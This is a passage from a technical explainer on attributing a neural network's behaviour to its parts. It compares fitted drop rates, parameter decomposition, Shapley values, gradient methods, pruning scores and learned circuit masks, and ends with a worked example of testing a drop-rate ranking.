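In the simplest case, g reflects how much error removing a subcomponent causes, relative to the penalty on g. Suppose removing the subcomponent completely adds a to the squared error on some input, and its contribution shrinks in proportion to the mask. The added error, averaged over the random masks, is then a(1 − g)²/3. With a penalty of λg, the best value of g is 1 − 3λ/(2a), or 0 if that is negative.

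| Error added by removing the part, a | Causal importance, λ = 0.05 | Causal importance, λ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.96 |

Unlike drop rates fitted with only a keep penalty, these values have a meaningful order at the best solution. But a small penalty pushes them all close to 1, and a large one distorts the output. As with drop rates, a value means little unless we know the penalty.

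The random masks also reveal parts whose effects cancel. Suppose one part adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1. Ordinary drop rates fitted to the network's own outputs can drop both, since removing them together leaves the output unchanged. Random masks usually remove different amounts of each, which changes the output, so both parts get a high causal importance. Copies remain a problem, because one of two interchangeable parts can still get a g of 0 while the other stays whole.

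### What the method recovered in toy models

Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. For the model with five features in two units, they allowed 20 subcomponents. The method found five, one for each feature, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The five had almost exactly the same directions as the original weights, and their lengths were within about 1% of the originals. The method also succeeded on a model with 40 features in ten units.

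They then inserted a layer that passes the two hidden units on unchanged. Feature splitting would have broken this layer into many pieces, but the method used only two, the smallest number that can add up to the layer. However, when the network uses a whole layer on every input, the choice of pieces is partly arbitrary, as in the rotation example. We then need to group pieces that are always active together before interpreting their importances.

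Another model appears to compute 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method found 100 subcomponents in the weights leading into those neurons, one for each function. When the penalty was too weak, many subcomponents were active for a single function, and when it was too strong, the importances fell well below 1 and the masked network's outputs were less accurate.

This test doesn't establish that the method can separate computations that share neurons. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025) show that the model mixes its inputs through noise in another part of the network, and they doubt that it computes in superposition at all. The decomposition may still describe the model's weights correctly.

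### From toy models to language models

In a language model, the same word can matter in one place and not in another. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) therefore let the function that predicts causal importance use the other words in the text. They first tested this on a two-layer model that finds an earlier occurrence of a symbol and repeats what followed it. The method recovered the expected two steps, using one subcomponent in each of five weight matrices and 11 in the sixth.

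They then decomposed GPT-2 small using only two sentences, one saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. The method found 96 active subcomponents. Removing two directions found for Bryant, or one for Woods, from the original weights made the model much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on unrelated facts.

With so few sentences, the subcomponents might learn a new way to produce the answer instead of the way GPT-2 does it. To make this harder, Christensen and Smith replaced only a random selection of layers at a time, so the subcomponents had to work alongside the original weights. The edits to the original model are more direct evidence, but they cover only a few directions.

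In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random masks rarely include the most harmful combination of removals, so they added masks chosen to do as much damage as possible within the limits set by g. They call this version adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 had a causal importance above zero at each position in the text. The table shows how well the model predicted text under different masks. The last column gives the share of the original training computation that would produce an equally good model.

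| Weights used | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the important subcomponents alone are far from a full account of the model, even though the increase in loss looks small. Some combinations of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents can also badly disrupt the output. When Bushnaq and colleagues spent 20 steps searching for harmful masks, the divergence from the original output was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.

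They argue that we shouldn't demand complete resistance to such searches, because a search can add up many tiny disturbances that superposition leaves between unrelated features. It is not yet settled whether weights that cause only such disturbances can safely be ignored. One article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series on how language models work, expresses some doubt that they can, and suggests that the answer may decide whether we can ever analyse a whole network.

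VPD avoided feature splitting in this model. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original number, and the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, relatives of sparse autoencoders that predict a layer's output from its input, the number of features in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The masks explain the difference, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow pieces and marked only one as important on each input, the masks would leave many of the other pieces partly on, and those pieces would together spoil the output.

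The decomposition also found functions shared among attention heads. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents directs attention to recent words in several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent words, while removing other subcomponents of the same matrix had little effect. With one drop rate per head, several heads would share credit for this function, much as the 100 units shared one feature.

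Causal importances can still mislead when used to rank subcomponents. The two members of this pair were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of words, so averaging g over a text would rank them near the top. A subcomponent that is important on only a few words would rank lower, even though it could have a larger effect on those words.

### Tying weights to features

The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* described parameter decomposition as more or less ready for larger models, but a later comparison casts doubt on this. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) trained VPD and their own method on one weight matrix from each of three models. They gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

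| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

They also removed the components that seemed to affect a chosen feature most and measured how much that feature changed compared with others. On Qwen-3-8B, their method's edits were 6.7 times as selective as removing random components, while VPD's were no better than random. They designed a rival to VPD and tested one matrix per model, so their results don't show how VPD would do if someone tuned it for a whole large model.

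Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions. Their method therefore jointly learns a sparse autoencoder and a decomposition of the weights, with one weight component for each feature. The components must reproduce the output of the matrix being studied, which gives a more direct training signal than the final output of a deep network.

But their method switches a component on whenever its feature is active. They left out VPD's random and adversarial masks after finding that these had mixed or harmful effects. An open gate therefore shows only that a feature is present, not that the network relies on it. The tied version of standout has the same weakness. To measure reliance, we would still have to remove the components or fit drop rates to them.

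## Choosing between drop rates and other attribution methods

An attribution method scores units or inputs for their part in a network's output. Fitting drop rates and removing units one at a time are both attribution methods. Two methods can give the same unit very different scores without either being wrong. The frozen network with unit a and the copies b₁ and b₂ is an example. Losing a, or losing both copies, raises the network's error by 1.

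| Method | a | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one unit from the full network | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep one unit and remove the rest | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Remove both copies together | – | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |
| Keep probability after a full fit, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, b₁ and b₂ could just as well swap places.

Removing b₁ alone shows whether the network would still work without it. To find out whether the network needs the information in b₁, we have to remove both copies. The fit finds a small set of units that is enough for the task, and for that purpose it doesn't matter which copy it keeps.

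### Shapley values as averages over keep probabilities

Besides averaging a unit's contribution over every joining order, we can calculate its Shapley value from keep probabilities. Give each unit its own keep probability, and measure performance as the reduction in error compared with a network that has lost all three units. The average performance over all masks is then

f = pₐ + 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

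*Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972) introduced functions of this kind for games, with players in place of units. Because f is linear in each keep probability, its slope in p₁ is the average performance with b₁ present minus the average with b₁ absent. This slope is 1 − p₂, since b₁ helps only when b₂ is absent.

We can put the units in a random order by giving each one a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When b₁ arrives at time t, each other unit has already arrived with probability t. The average contribution of b₁ is therefore the slope of f when every keep probability equals t. All arrival times are equally likely, so the Shapley value is the average of this slope over t from 0 to 1. For b₁, that is the average of 1 − t, or 0.5.

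The next table adds a "partner", one of two units that together add 1 and separately add nothing.

| Keep probability shared by all units | Slope for a | Slope for a copy | Slope for a partner | What the slope measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | What the unit does alone |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Banzhaf value |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Effect of removing only this unit |
| Average from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Shapley value |

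Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, proved the result for a drop rate of 0.5, where many fits of drop rates also start. The slopes at drop rates of 0 and 1 show whether a unit has a backup or needs help from other units, but the Shapley value doesn't, because it is the same for copies and partners.

A fitted rate depends on the slope only at the rates the fit has reached, which usually differ between units. In a fit that starts at 0.5, both copies begin with a slope of 0.5. Once the fit has kept b₁ and dropped b₂, b₁ has a slope of 1, as if it were working alone, and b₂ has a slope of 0, as if it were a spare in the full network.

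We can still use random masks to estimate Shapley values if we don't learn the drop rates. Okhrati and Lipani (2020), in *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values*, give all inputs the same keep probability and raise it in steps from 0 to 1. At each step, they draw a few masks and compare the output with and without each input. They also use the opposite of each mask, which keeps only the inputs that the original drops. Their estimates varied less than those from an older method that samples random orderings of the inputs.

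Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026), in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, note that this way of stepping through the keep probabilities gives biased estimates. They calculate the slopes at 0 and 1 exactly, sample the slopes in between, and combine them with Simpson's rule, a standard formula for averaging a curve from a few points. If no interaction has an order above 4, three points are enough:

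Shapley value = (slope at 0 + 4 × slope at 0.5 + slope at 1) / 6.

For a copy, this is (1 + 2 + 0) / 6 = 0.5. With larger interactions the formula is approximate, and in a real network we still need many masks to estimate the middle slope.

### What Shapley values cost

In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) estimated Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that detects the same pattern everywhere in an image. They replaced each removed filter's output with its average and measured the network's overall accuracy.

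Removing the ten filters with the highest values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing twenty cut it to 8%. Removing twenty random filters made no difference. The top filters clearly matter as a group, but random selection is a weak baseline, since ranking filters by removing them one at a time would probably beat it too.

On a smaller network with 2,976 filters, simple sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. Ghorbani and Zou reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by sampling only those whose place in the top 100 was still uncertain. They cut the computation roughly another tenfold by skipping cases where so few filters remained that the network had stopped working.

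Those broken networks also make Shapley values harder to interpret. Low keep probabilities count as much in the average as high ones, but a deep network with most of its units missing is very different from the one we want to understand.

### Gradients as a cheaper estimate

Measuring the effect of removing each unit in turn takes at least one run of the network per unit. Attribution patching estimates all these effects together. It uses one backward pass to calculate every unit's gradient, which is how fast the output changes as the unit's activation changes. It then multiplies each gradient by the difference between the unit's activation and its replacement.

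Gradient-based attribution works well if the output changes linearly with a feature's activation a. But suppose the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − 2a). Removing the feature, which changes a from 1 to 0, also reduces the output from 1 to 0. Yet the output is flat around a = 1, so the gradient there is zero and the feature appears useless.

Integrated gradients, a method originally developed for inputs, solves this by gradually raising the values from a baseline, such as zero, and averaging the gradient along the way. In the example, the gradient is 2 until a reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so the average is 1. If the next layer combines the copies as 1 − ReLU(1 − b₁ − b₂), each copy gets an attribution of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

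Integrated gradients and the Shapley value don't always agree, because an activation at half strength differs from one that is present half the time. If the output is x₁x₂² and both inputs are 1, integrated gradients give ⅓ to x₁ and ⅔ to x₂, while the Shapley value gives ½ to each.

Conductance extends integrated gradients to hidden units. It moves the network's inputs away from the baseline in small steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in the hidden unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. The unit's score is the sum of these products. Ghorbani and Zou object that methods of this type mostly explain single predictions and capture interactions only between nearby layers.

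In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), attribution patching underestimated the effect of one important attention head by a factor of 4.4. On another task, it recovered 70.1% of the five GPT-2 heads that mattered most when removed alone. Integrated gradients recovered 73.0%, and a correction for the curvature of the output recovered 83.2%. These figures use the effects of removing single heads as the ground truth, so even a method with a perfect score would miss heads that duplicate each other.

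Methods that divide up the whole output can also mislead us about how a model responds to changes near a given input. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues about methods whose scores are linear and add up to the total, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. The theorem shows that inferring these responses from such scores can sometimes be no better than random guessing. The copies are a simple example, because each gets 0.5 although removing either one changes nothing.

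### Drop rates for a single image

Rates fitted to a whole dataset describe average reliance. Suppose removing a variable raises the loss by 1 on one example in 100 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.01, so a fit to the dataset with λ = 0.05 drops it, while a fit to that one example keeps it. *Dropout Feature Ranking* fits rates to the whole dataset because explanations of single examples are hard to combine into an overall ranking.

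We can fit rates to a single image by giving each pixel or patch its own keep probability and running the frozen network on many masked versions of the image. We then search for either the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction or the smallest part whose removal destroys it. If several patches each carry enough evidence on their own, the first search keeps only one of them, while the second has to remove them all. If the prediction needs several patches together, the first search keeps them all, while the second removes only one.

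| | Fit that preserves the output | Fit that destroys the output |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies | Keeps one | Drops both |
| Two partners | Keeps both | Drops one |

In the three-unit network, let dₐ, d₁ and d₂ be the drop rates, and charge 0.2 for each unit dropped. The destroying fit maximises

dₐ + d₁d₂ − 0.2(dₐ + d₁ + d₂).

The best solution drops all three units, which gives 1.4, so this fit finds both copies. High drop rates mark the important units here, which reverses the usual reading. A fit that starts with all the drop rates near 0 finds only *a*, because dropping one copy does no damage while the other remains.

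Chang, Creager and colleagues (2019) use the destroying version of the question in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*. They ask which parts of an image would most change the classifier's decision if they were hidden. The paper's other title, *Explaining Image Classifiers by Adaptive Dropout and Generative In-filling*, makes the connection with drop rates clearer.

One method fills each missing region of an image with plausible content from a generative model, based on the rest of the image. Painting the region grey instead could change the prediction just because the classifier wasn't trained on images with grey squares in them. But with generated content, the result depends partly on what the generative model produces. If it replaces a dog's ear with another dog's ear, the prediction may not change, and the ear may seem not to matter even if the classifier relies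 on it.

Fitting a new mask to each image is slow. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) instead train a second network to produce each mask in a single pass. This network can produce a wrong mask for an unfamiliar image, so fitting a mask directly may be worth the extra time when the prediction is important.

### Scores made for pruning

Pruning methods score units to decide which ones to delete. The score might be the size of a unit's weights, its typical activation or an estimate of the damage from removing it. The remaining units must work together without the deleted ones, so a score based on removing one unit at a time can fail badly. For example, b₁ and b₂ both score 0 by this method, but deleting every unit that scores 0 raises the error by 1.

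Measuring again after each deletion avoids this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes ACDC, an automated method that repeatedly removes the connections with the smallest measured effects. If we apply the same procedure to units, it deletes one copy and then keeps the other because the other now matters. A fully fitted mask gives the same result.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) compared ten methods of choosing what to delete from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Each method deleted 30% of the structure being pruned, and the pruned models were tested on a set of yes-or-no questions. The table shows three of the ten methods. Perplexity, which was 11 before pruning, measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

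| Method | Share of original accuracy kept | Perplexity after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| IBCircuit | 98.6% | 156 |
| Attribution patching | 86.6% | 90 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 57.1% | 36 |

*IBCircuit* (2026) criticises methods that treat components as independent, which may help explain its good accuracy here. But it also did the most damage of the three to ordinary text prediction, so the units it kept were enough to answer the questions but not much else. The last method got only 43% of the questions right, compared with the original accuracy of 75.5%, which is worse than guessing.

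How the ten methods compare also depends on what replaces the removed parts. An earlier test kept the parts each method chose and patched the others with values from different prompts. Methods that did better on that test tended to produce pruned models that kept less accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.78. The pruning comparison used one random seed and one set of questions, so we shouldn't expect the same correlation everywhere. Still, the result suggests testing a ranking with the kind of removal we care about.

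### Learned gates in language models

Arora and colleagues list a 2019 study by Voita and colleagues among works that used learned masks to prune language models. Researchers now mostly use such masks to find circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, MIB, lets us compare learned masks with other methods.

MIB scores both components and the connections between them. It keeps the highest-scoring parts, which form a circuit, and replaces the rest with values from a contrasting prompt. Faithfulness is 1 if the circuit favors the right answer as strongly as the full model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with everything replaced. The first three result columns show the average distance from 1 across circuits of different sizes, so lower is better.

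| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Finding a known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients along the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

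The learned mask uses Li and Janson's fitting method. It did about as well as the gradient methods on three of the four tests and worse on multiple choice, even though it considers many connections together. Mueller and colleagues could not run it on their larger models because it needed too much memory. Exact removal did badly on Qwen-2.5, possibly because it was so slow that they had to use fewer examples. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known circuit, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

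*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on the benchmark. One team started its learned mask from gradient scores. The scores here are average faithfulness, with no penalty for values above 1, so higher is better. On GPT-2's name task, the mask scored 2.37, compared with 1.85 for the gradient scores it started from and 2.30 for exact removal of single connections. Averaging the mask with three gradient methods gave 2.43. On Qwen-2.5, the mask improved the name score only from 1.63 to 1.71 and left the multiple-choice score at 1.16. Starting from gradient scores seems sensible, but the competition had no mask with an ordinary start for comparison.

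By September 2026, a learned mask, Arora and colleagues' Matryoshka attribution, led the benchmark's official leaderboard. It learns one score for each component. Each training step picks a random k and sets the gates to σ(score + constant), choosing the constant so that the gates add up to k. Because k keeps changing, training has to rank all the components well instead of finding one good set, and there is no keep penalty to choose. Training separate masks at many sizes took about 50 times as much compute.

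Matryoshka attribution averaged 5.6 across the leaderboard's models and tasks, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score of 5.6 means the selected parts favored the right answer several times as strongly as the full model did. We would expect this from a mask that leaves out components that reduce support for the right answer. Those components are still part of what the full model does, so the score is better evidence that the method finds helpful parts than that it measures reliance.

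Learning an order doesn't solve the problem of copies either. After a single step of plain gradient descent, Matryoshka's average scores match a version of integrated gradients, which gives b₁ and b₂ equal shares. But the best final order must put one of the copies last, because that copy adds nothing once a and the other copy are included.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) instead train a mask to harm the model's performance. Their method, JuntaLearner, draws sets of attention heads, replaces their values with those from another prompt, and raises the scores of heads in the sets whose replacement does the most harm. The sets start large, so that a head and its backup can be removed together, and shrink during training, which helps to distinguish the effects of individual heads.

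Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure how much performance a network loses when a circuit is removed. In the three-unit network, keeping only a and b₁ gives a faithfulness of 1, but removing them loses only half of the performance, because b₂ takes over. On this removal measure, JuntaLearner beat Matryoshka and the gradient methods on five tasks and three models, and did at least as well as removing heads one at a time. It also beat Matryoshka's published circuits on MIB's distance measure, which penalises scores above 1. The same group introduced both JuntaLearner and the removal measure, so an independent comparison would be useful.

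Results on GPT-2's name task show how much single removals can mislead. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues held some later heads at their normal values, so that these could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Holding values fixed would not help with b₁ and b₂, which are both always active. If b₂ keeps its normal value, removing b₁ still does no damage, and only removing both shows that they matter.

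JuntaLearner trains its scores with Adam, so the final scores may not reflect how large the effects were. The method therefore ranks heads by adding up the slopes recorded during training, after limiting extreme values. Anyone who fits drop rates with Adam faces the same problem and could do the same.

### Matching the method to the question

Methods can also disagree because they describe different models. *Dropout Feature Ranking for Deep Learning Models* fitted drop rates to a neural network that predicts from 903 genes whether cancer cells respond to the drug bortezomib. It compared the resulting ranking with one from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and the two top-ten lists shared only two genes. The paper found support in medical research for the top two genes in the drop-rate ranking. The forest's ranking can't confirm or refute a claim about the network,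 because it describes which genes the forest uses.

When all the methods apply to the same frozen network, these are the main differences:

| Method | Cost | Replacement or baseline | Two copies | Two partners | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single removal | At least one run per unit | Replacement | Neither matters | Both matter fully | One input or an average |
| Neuron Shapley | Often thousands of samples per unit | Replacement | Share the credit | Share the credit | Usually a dataset |
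| Integrated gradients and conductance | A few passes for all units | Baseline | Usually share the credit | Usually share the credit | One input, or an average |
| Pruning scores | From almost nothing to one run per unit | Usually zero | May delete both | Depends on the score | Usually a dataset |
| Learned gates that preserve the output | Often thousands of training steps for all units | Replacement | Keep one | Keep both or neither | One input or a dataset |

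For a large model, it makes sense to use gradients to find candidates and then remove the candidates, alone and in groups. Learned gates are worth their extra cost when we need a set of units that works together. The choice also depends on what we mean by reliance:

| Question | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| What would the full network lose without this unit? | Remove the unit alone |
| Does the network need what these units have in common? | Remove them together |
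| How much credit should each unit get for the result? | Shapley values |
| Which of many thousands of units are worth testing? | Integrated gradients or attribution patching |
| Which small set of units is enough for the task? | Drop rates fitted to preserve the output |
| Which small set, if removed, would stop the network doing the task? | Drop rates fitted to destroy the output |
| Which parts of this image does the prediction depend on? | Drop rates fitted to that image, with plausible content in the gaps |

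## Testing a drop-rate ranking, with a worked example

Suppose someone wants to rank six units of a frozen network by how much the network relies on them, and fits a drop rate to each unit, with λ = 0.05 and every keep probability starting at 0.5. The network and all its numbers are invented. The last column gives the rise in loss on new examples from removing each unit alone.

| Unit | Keep probability | Cost of removing it alone |
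|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Units 3 and 4 have much higher keep probabilities than units 5 and 6, but units 3 and 4 rank lowest by cost. Seven steps, taken in order, explain why the two rankings disagree.

### 1. State what "relies on" means

This step is to write down which removal the claim is about, including what replaces the unit, which other units are present, and which inputs are used. In the example, the claim is that replacing a unit's activation with its average, while leaving the rest of the network intact, changes the network's own output. If no ablation result could count against the claim, it fails at this step and needs rewording before the test continues.

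The test must also match the claim, and retraining the network is the easiest way to end up with a test that doesn't. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test called remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. It replaces the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest with the average colour, in both the training and the test images, and trains new networks on the altered training images. If the ranking is good, the new networks should be much less accurate.

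When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from about 77% to 0.5%, but retrained networks still reached 63.5%. Most of the original network's loss therefore came from the images being unfamiliar rather than from missing information, which was a strong reason to retrain. Under ROAR, three common ranking methods, including integrated gradients, did no better than a random ranking.

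However, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR as more an indicator of the dataset's key features than a measure of one particular model.

Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data in which only four of 16 inputs carried information about the label. The worst possible ranking put the other 12 first. Removing inputs in that order quickly worsened the original linear model's predictions, while retrained models did no worse until informative inputs were removed. The researchers conclude that ROAR evaluated the ranking correctly and the test without retraining did not. But all 16 inputs also contained the same random noise, so the original model could use the 12 uninformative inputs to subtract that noise from the other four. If it did, it relied on those 12 inputs, and the test without retraining correctly detected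 that.

ROAR scores can also improve for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps of important pixels before running the test. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. With blurred maps, the test removes pixels in solid patches, which seems to destroy more of what a new network could learn from. On bird photographs, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but only 5% after one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

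For a claim about reliance, it is better to keep the weights frozen and deal with strange activations by choosing a good replacement.

### 2. Find out what set the rates

Testing a drop-rate ranking involves checking whether the weights were still training when the rates were learned, whether the loss used true labels or the network's own outputs, and what pushed the drop rates above zero. The ranking fails this check if the rule that sets the rates ignores a unit's effect on the output, as tied standout does, or gives important units high drop rates. The remedy is to freeze the network and fit new rates.

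The six rates come from a fit that froze the network, used the network's own outputs as targets, and included a keep penalty but no entropy term. Such a fit has a best solution in which every rate is 0 or 1, so the intermediate values suggest that the fit stopped early. We shouldn't treat the difference between 0.84 and 0.82 as meaningful.

If the documentation is unclear, a randomisation check can help. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared each new map with the original. One method, guided backpropagation, gave nearly the same map no matter how many layers they randomised. Maps from plain gradients changed, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned.

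"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels and compared their maps with maps from networks trained on the correct labels. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't explain what the network learned about the labels.

Looking at the maps was a poor way to judge them. Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost at once when they kept the signs.

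We can run the same check on drop rates by randomising the layers after the masked units and obtaining the rates again. Rates that depend on the network's output should change, while rates based only on the units' activations will not, because the randomised layers come later. Passing the check shows only that the rates depend on the later weights, so a ranking that passes can still be wrong.

### 3. Fit again with other penalties, seeds and starts

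Chang and colleagues found agreement across five seeds for input variables, but the roles of Llama's attention heads were much less stable. Any ranking of hidden units therefore needs its own repeated runs. Suppose we refit the six units until their drop rates stop changing.

| λ | Starting keep probability | Units kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 5, 6 and either 3 or 4 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1, 2 and either 3 or 4 |
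| 0.05 | 0.99 | 1, 2, 5, 6 and either 3 or 4 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 and either 3 or 4 |

The seed determines whether the fit keeps unit 3 or unit 4. The fit keeps or drops units 5 and 6 together, depending on the penalty and the starting point. At λ = 0.25, it drops unit 2 but keeps one of units 3 and 4, although removing either of those alone does almost no harm.

This step fails if the kept units change. The next step is then to record which units replace each other and which appear together.

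Large changes between fits are common. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, fitted masks to the connections of frozen GPT-2 on the name task. Twenty fits with different random starts averaged 99.95% accuracy and kept about 987 connections each. Only 20 connections appeared in all twenty fits, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. Counting only the connections found in every fit exaggerates the disagreement, but Chen and colleagues also compared fits in pairs. After finding one mask, they fitted another with a penalty for reusing the first mask's connections. GPT-2 completed every sentence correctly with either mask, and the two masks shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in at least one of them. That is roughly twice what two random sets of the same sizes would share.

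The choice of loss strongly affected how much the masks overlapped. With a second fitting method, the two least similar masks shared 34% of their combined connections when the fit matched the model's full output, and 6% when it used just the task's answers. Matching the full output is also better for claims about reliance, because a mask that gets the answer by another route is less likely to fit well.

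A ranking should be tested under different analysis choices as well as different seeds. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether two analysts using the same software on GPT-2's name task would reach the same conclusion. He varied seven choices, such as the replacement for removed parts and the measure of performance, with every option taken from published code. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a conclusion, and 73% of pairs of those conclusions disagreed. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Fixing the performance measure reduced the disagreement to 59%, while fixing the seed, which chose the test sentences, barely changed it.

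Mahale registered his plan before running the main analysis, but the study covered only one model and one task and used gradient-based methods rather than fitted masks. Some of the disagreement came from comparing sets of very different sizes. Among sets of the same size, 27% of pairs disagreed, compared with 42% for random sets.

When two fits keep different units, it helps to test each set on the other fit's examples. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* did this with 75 sets of connections from five Pythia models, found using a copying task with common or rare words. The sets differed in structure but worked almost equally well on each other's words. Mahale, by contrast, found almost no functional agreement between sets. The results may differ because Mahale changed the method's settings, while the Pythia study changed only the words.

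Fits can also disagree because the data mix several tasks. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that sentences with different templates used distinct parts of a model, and recommends analysing each template separately. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in the name task. When they took masks they had already found and deleted three connections that seemed essential, average accuracy fell to 52%, and new fits that could not use those connections never got above 80%. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names and fitted each kind separately, sparse masks without those connections worked well.

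Another remedy is to combine many runs. *Certified Circuits* (2026) combined 1,000 runs with random deletions for each result, and any two results for an image classifier then shared about 97% of their combined parts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends keeping whatever most runs select. But if three units are interchangeable and each run keeps only one, each survives in about a third of the runs, so a majority vote drops all three.

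### 4. Compare the rates with single removals on held-out data

A test of the ranking should fit the rates on one set of examples and measure removals on another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for instance, selects components using 1,000 prompts and measures the damage from removing them on 200 others.

For the six units, the keep probabilities give the ranks 1 to 6 in order. The removal costs give them the ranks 1, 2, 5, 6, 3 and 4. The rank differences are 0, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 16. Spearman's correlation is therefore

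1 − (6 × 16) / (6 × 35) = 0.54.

A random order of six units would match at least this well about 15% of the time, so the overall agreement is weak evidence for the ranking. The individual disagreements are more informative. The two methods agree exactly on units 1 and 2 and differ only among the other four.

The ranking fails this test if the correlation is low, or if it is high but has a few large exceptions. In either case, it helps to list two kinds of units separately. Units like 3 and 4, which have a low drop rate but barely affect performance when removed, may have backups. Units like 5 and 6, which have a high drop rate but clearly hurt performance when removed, may work only in combination.

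Small differences in effect between units may be due to chance. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that even exactly measured effects in GPT-2 varied greatly from one sentence to the next. To see how much this variation matters, they drew 100 new datasets from the original examples, allowing repeats, and ran the whole analysis on each. If we did this for the six units, units 5 and 6 might well change order from one dataset to another, since their effects are 0.09 and 0.08.

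### 5. Remove the suspicious units in pairs

Six units form only 15 pairs, so we could test them all here. In a larger network, we can start with the units on the two lists. For each pair, we compare the performance drop from removing both units with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone.

| Pair | Sum of separate costs | Cost of removing both | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 0.01 | 0.30 | +0.29 |
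| 5 and 6 | 0.17 | 0.09 | −0.08 |

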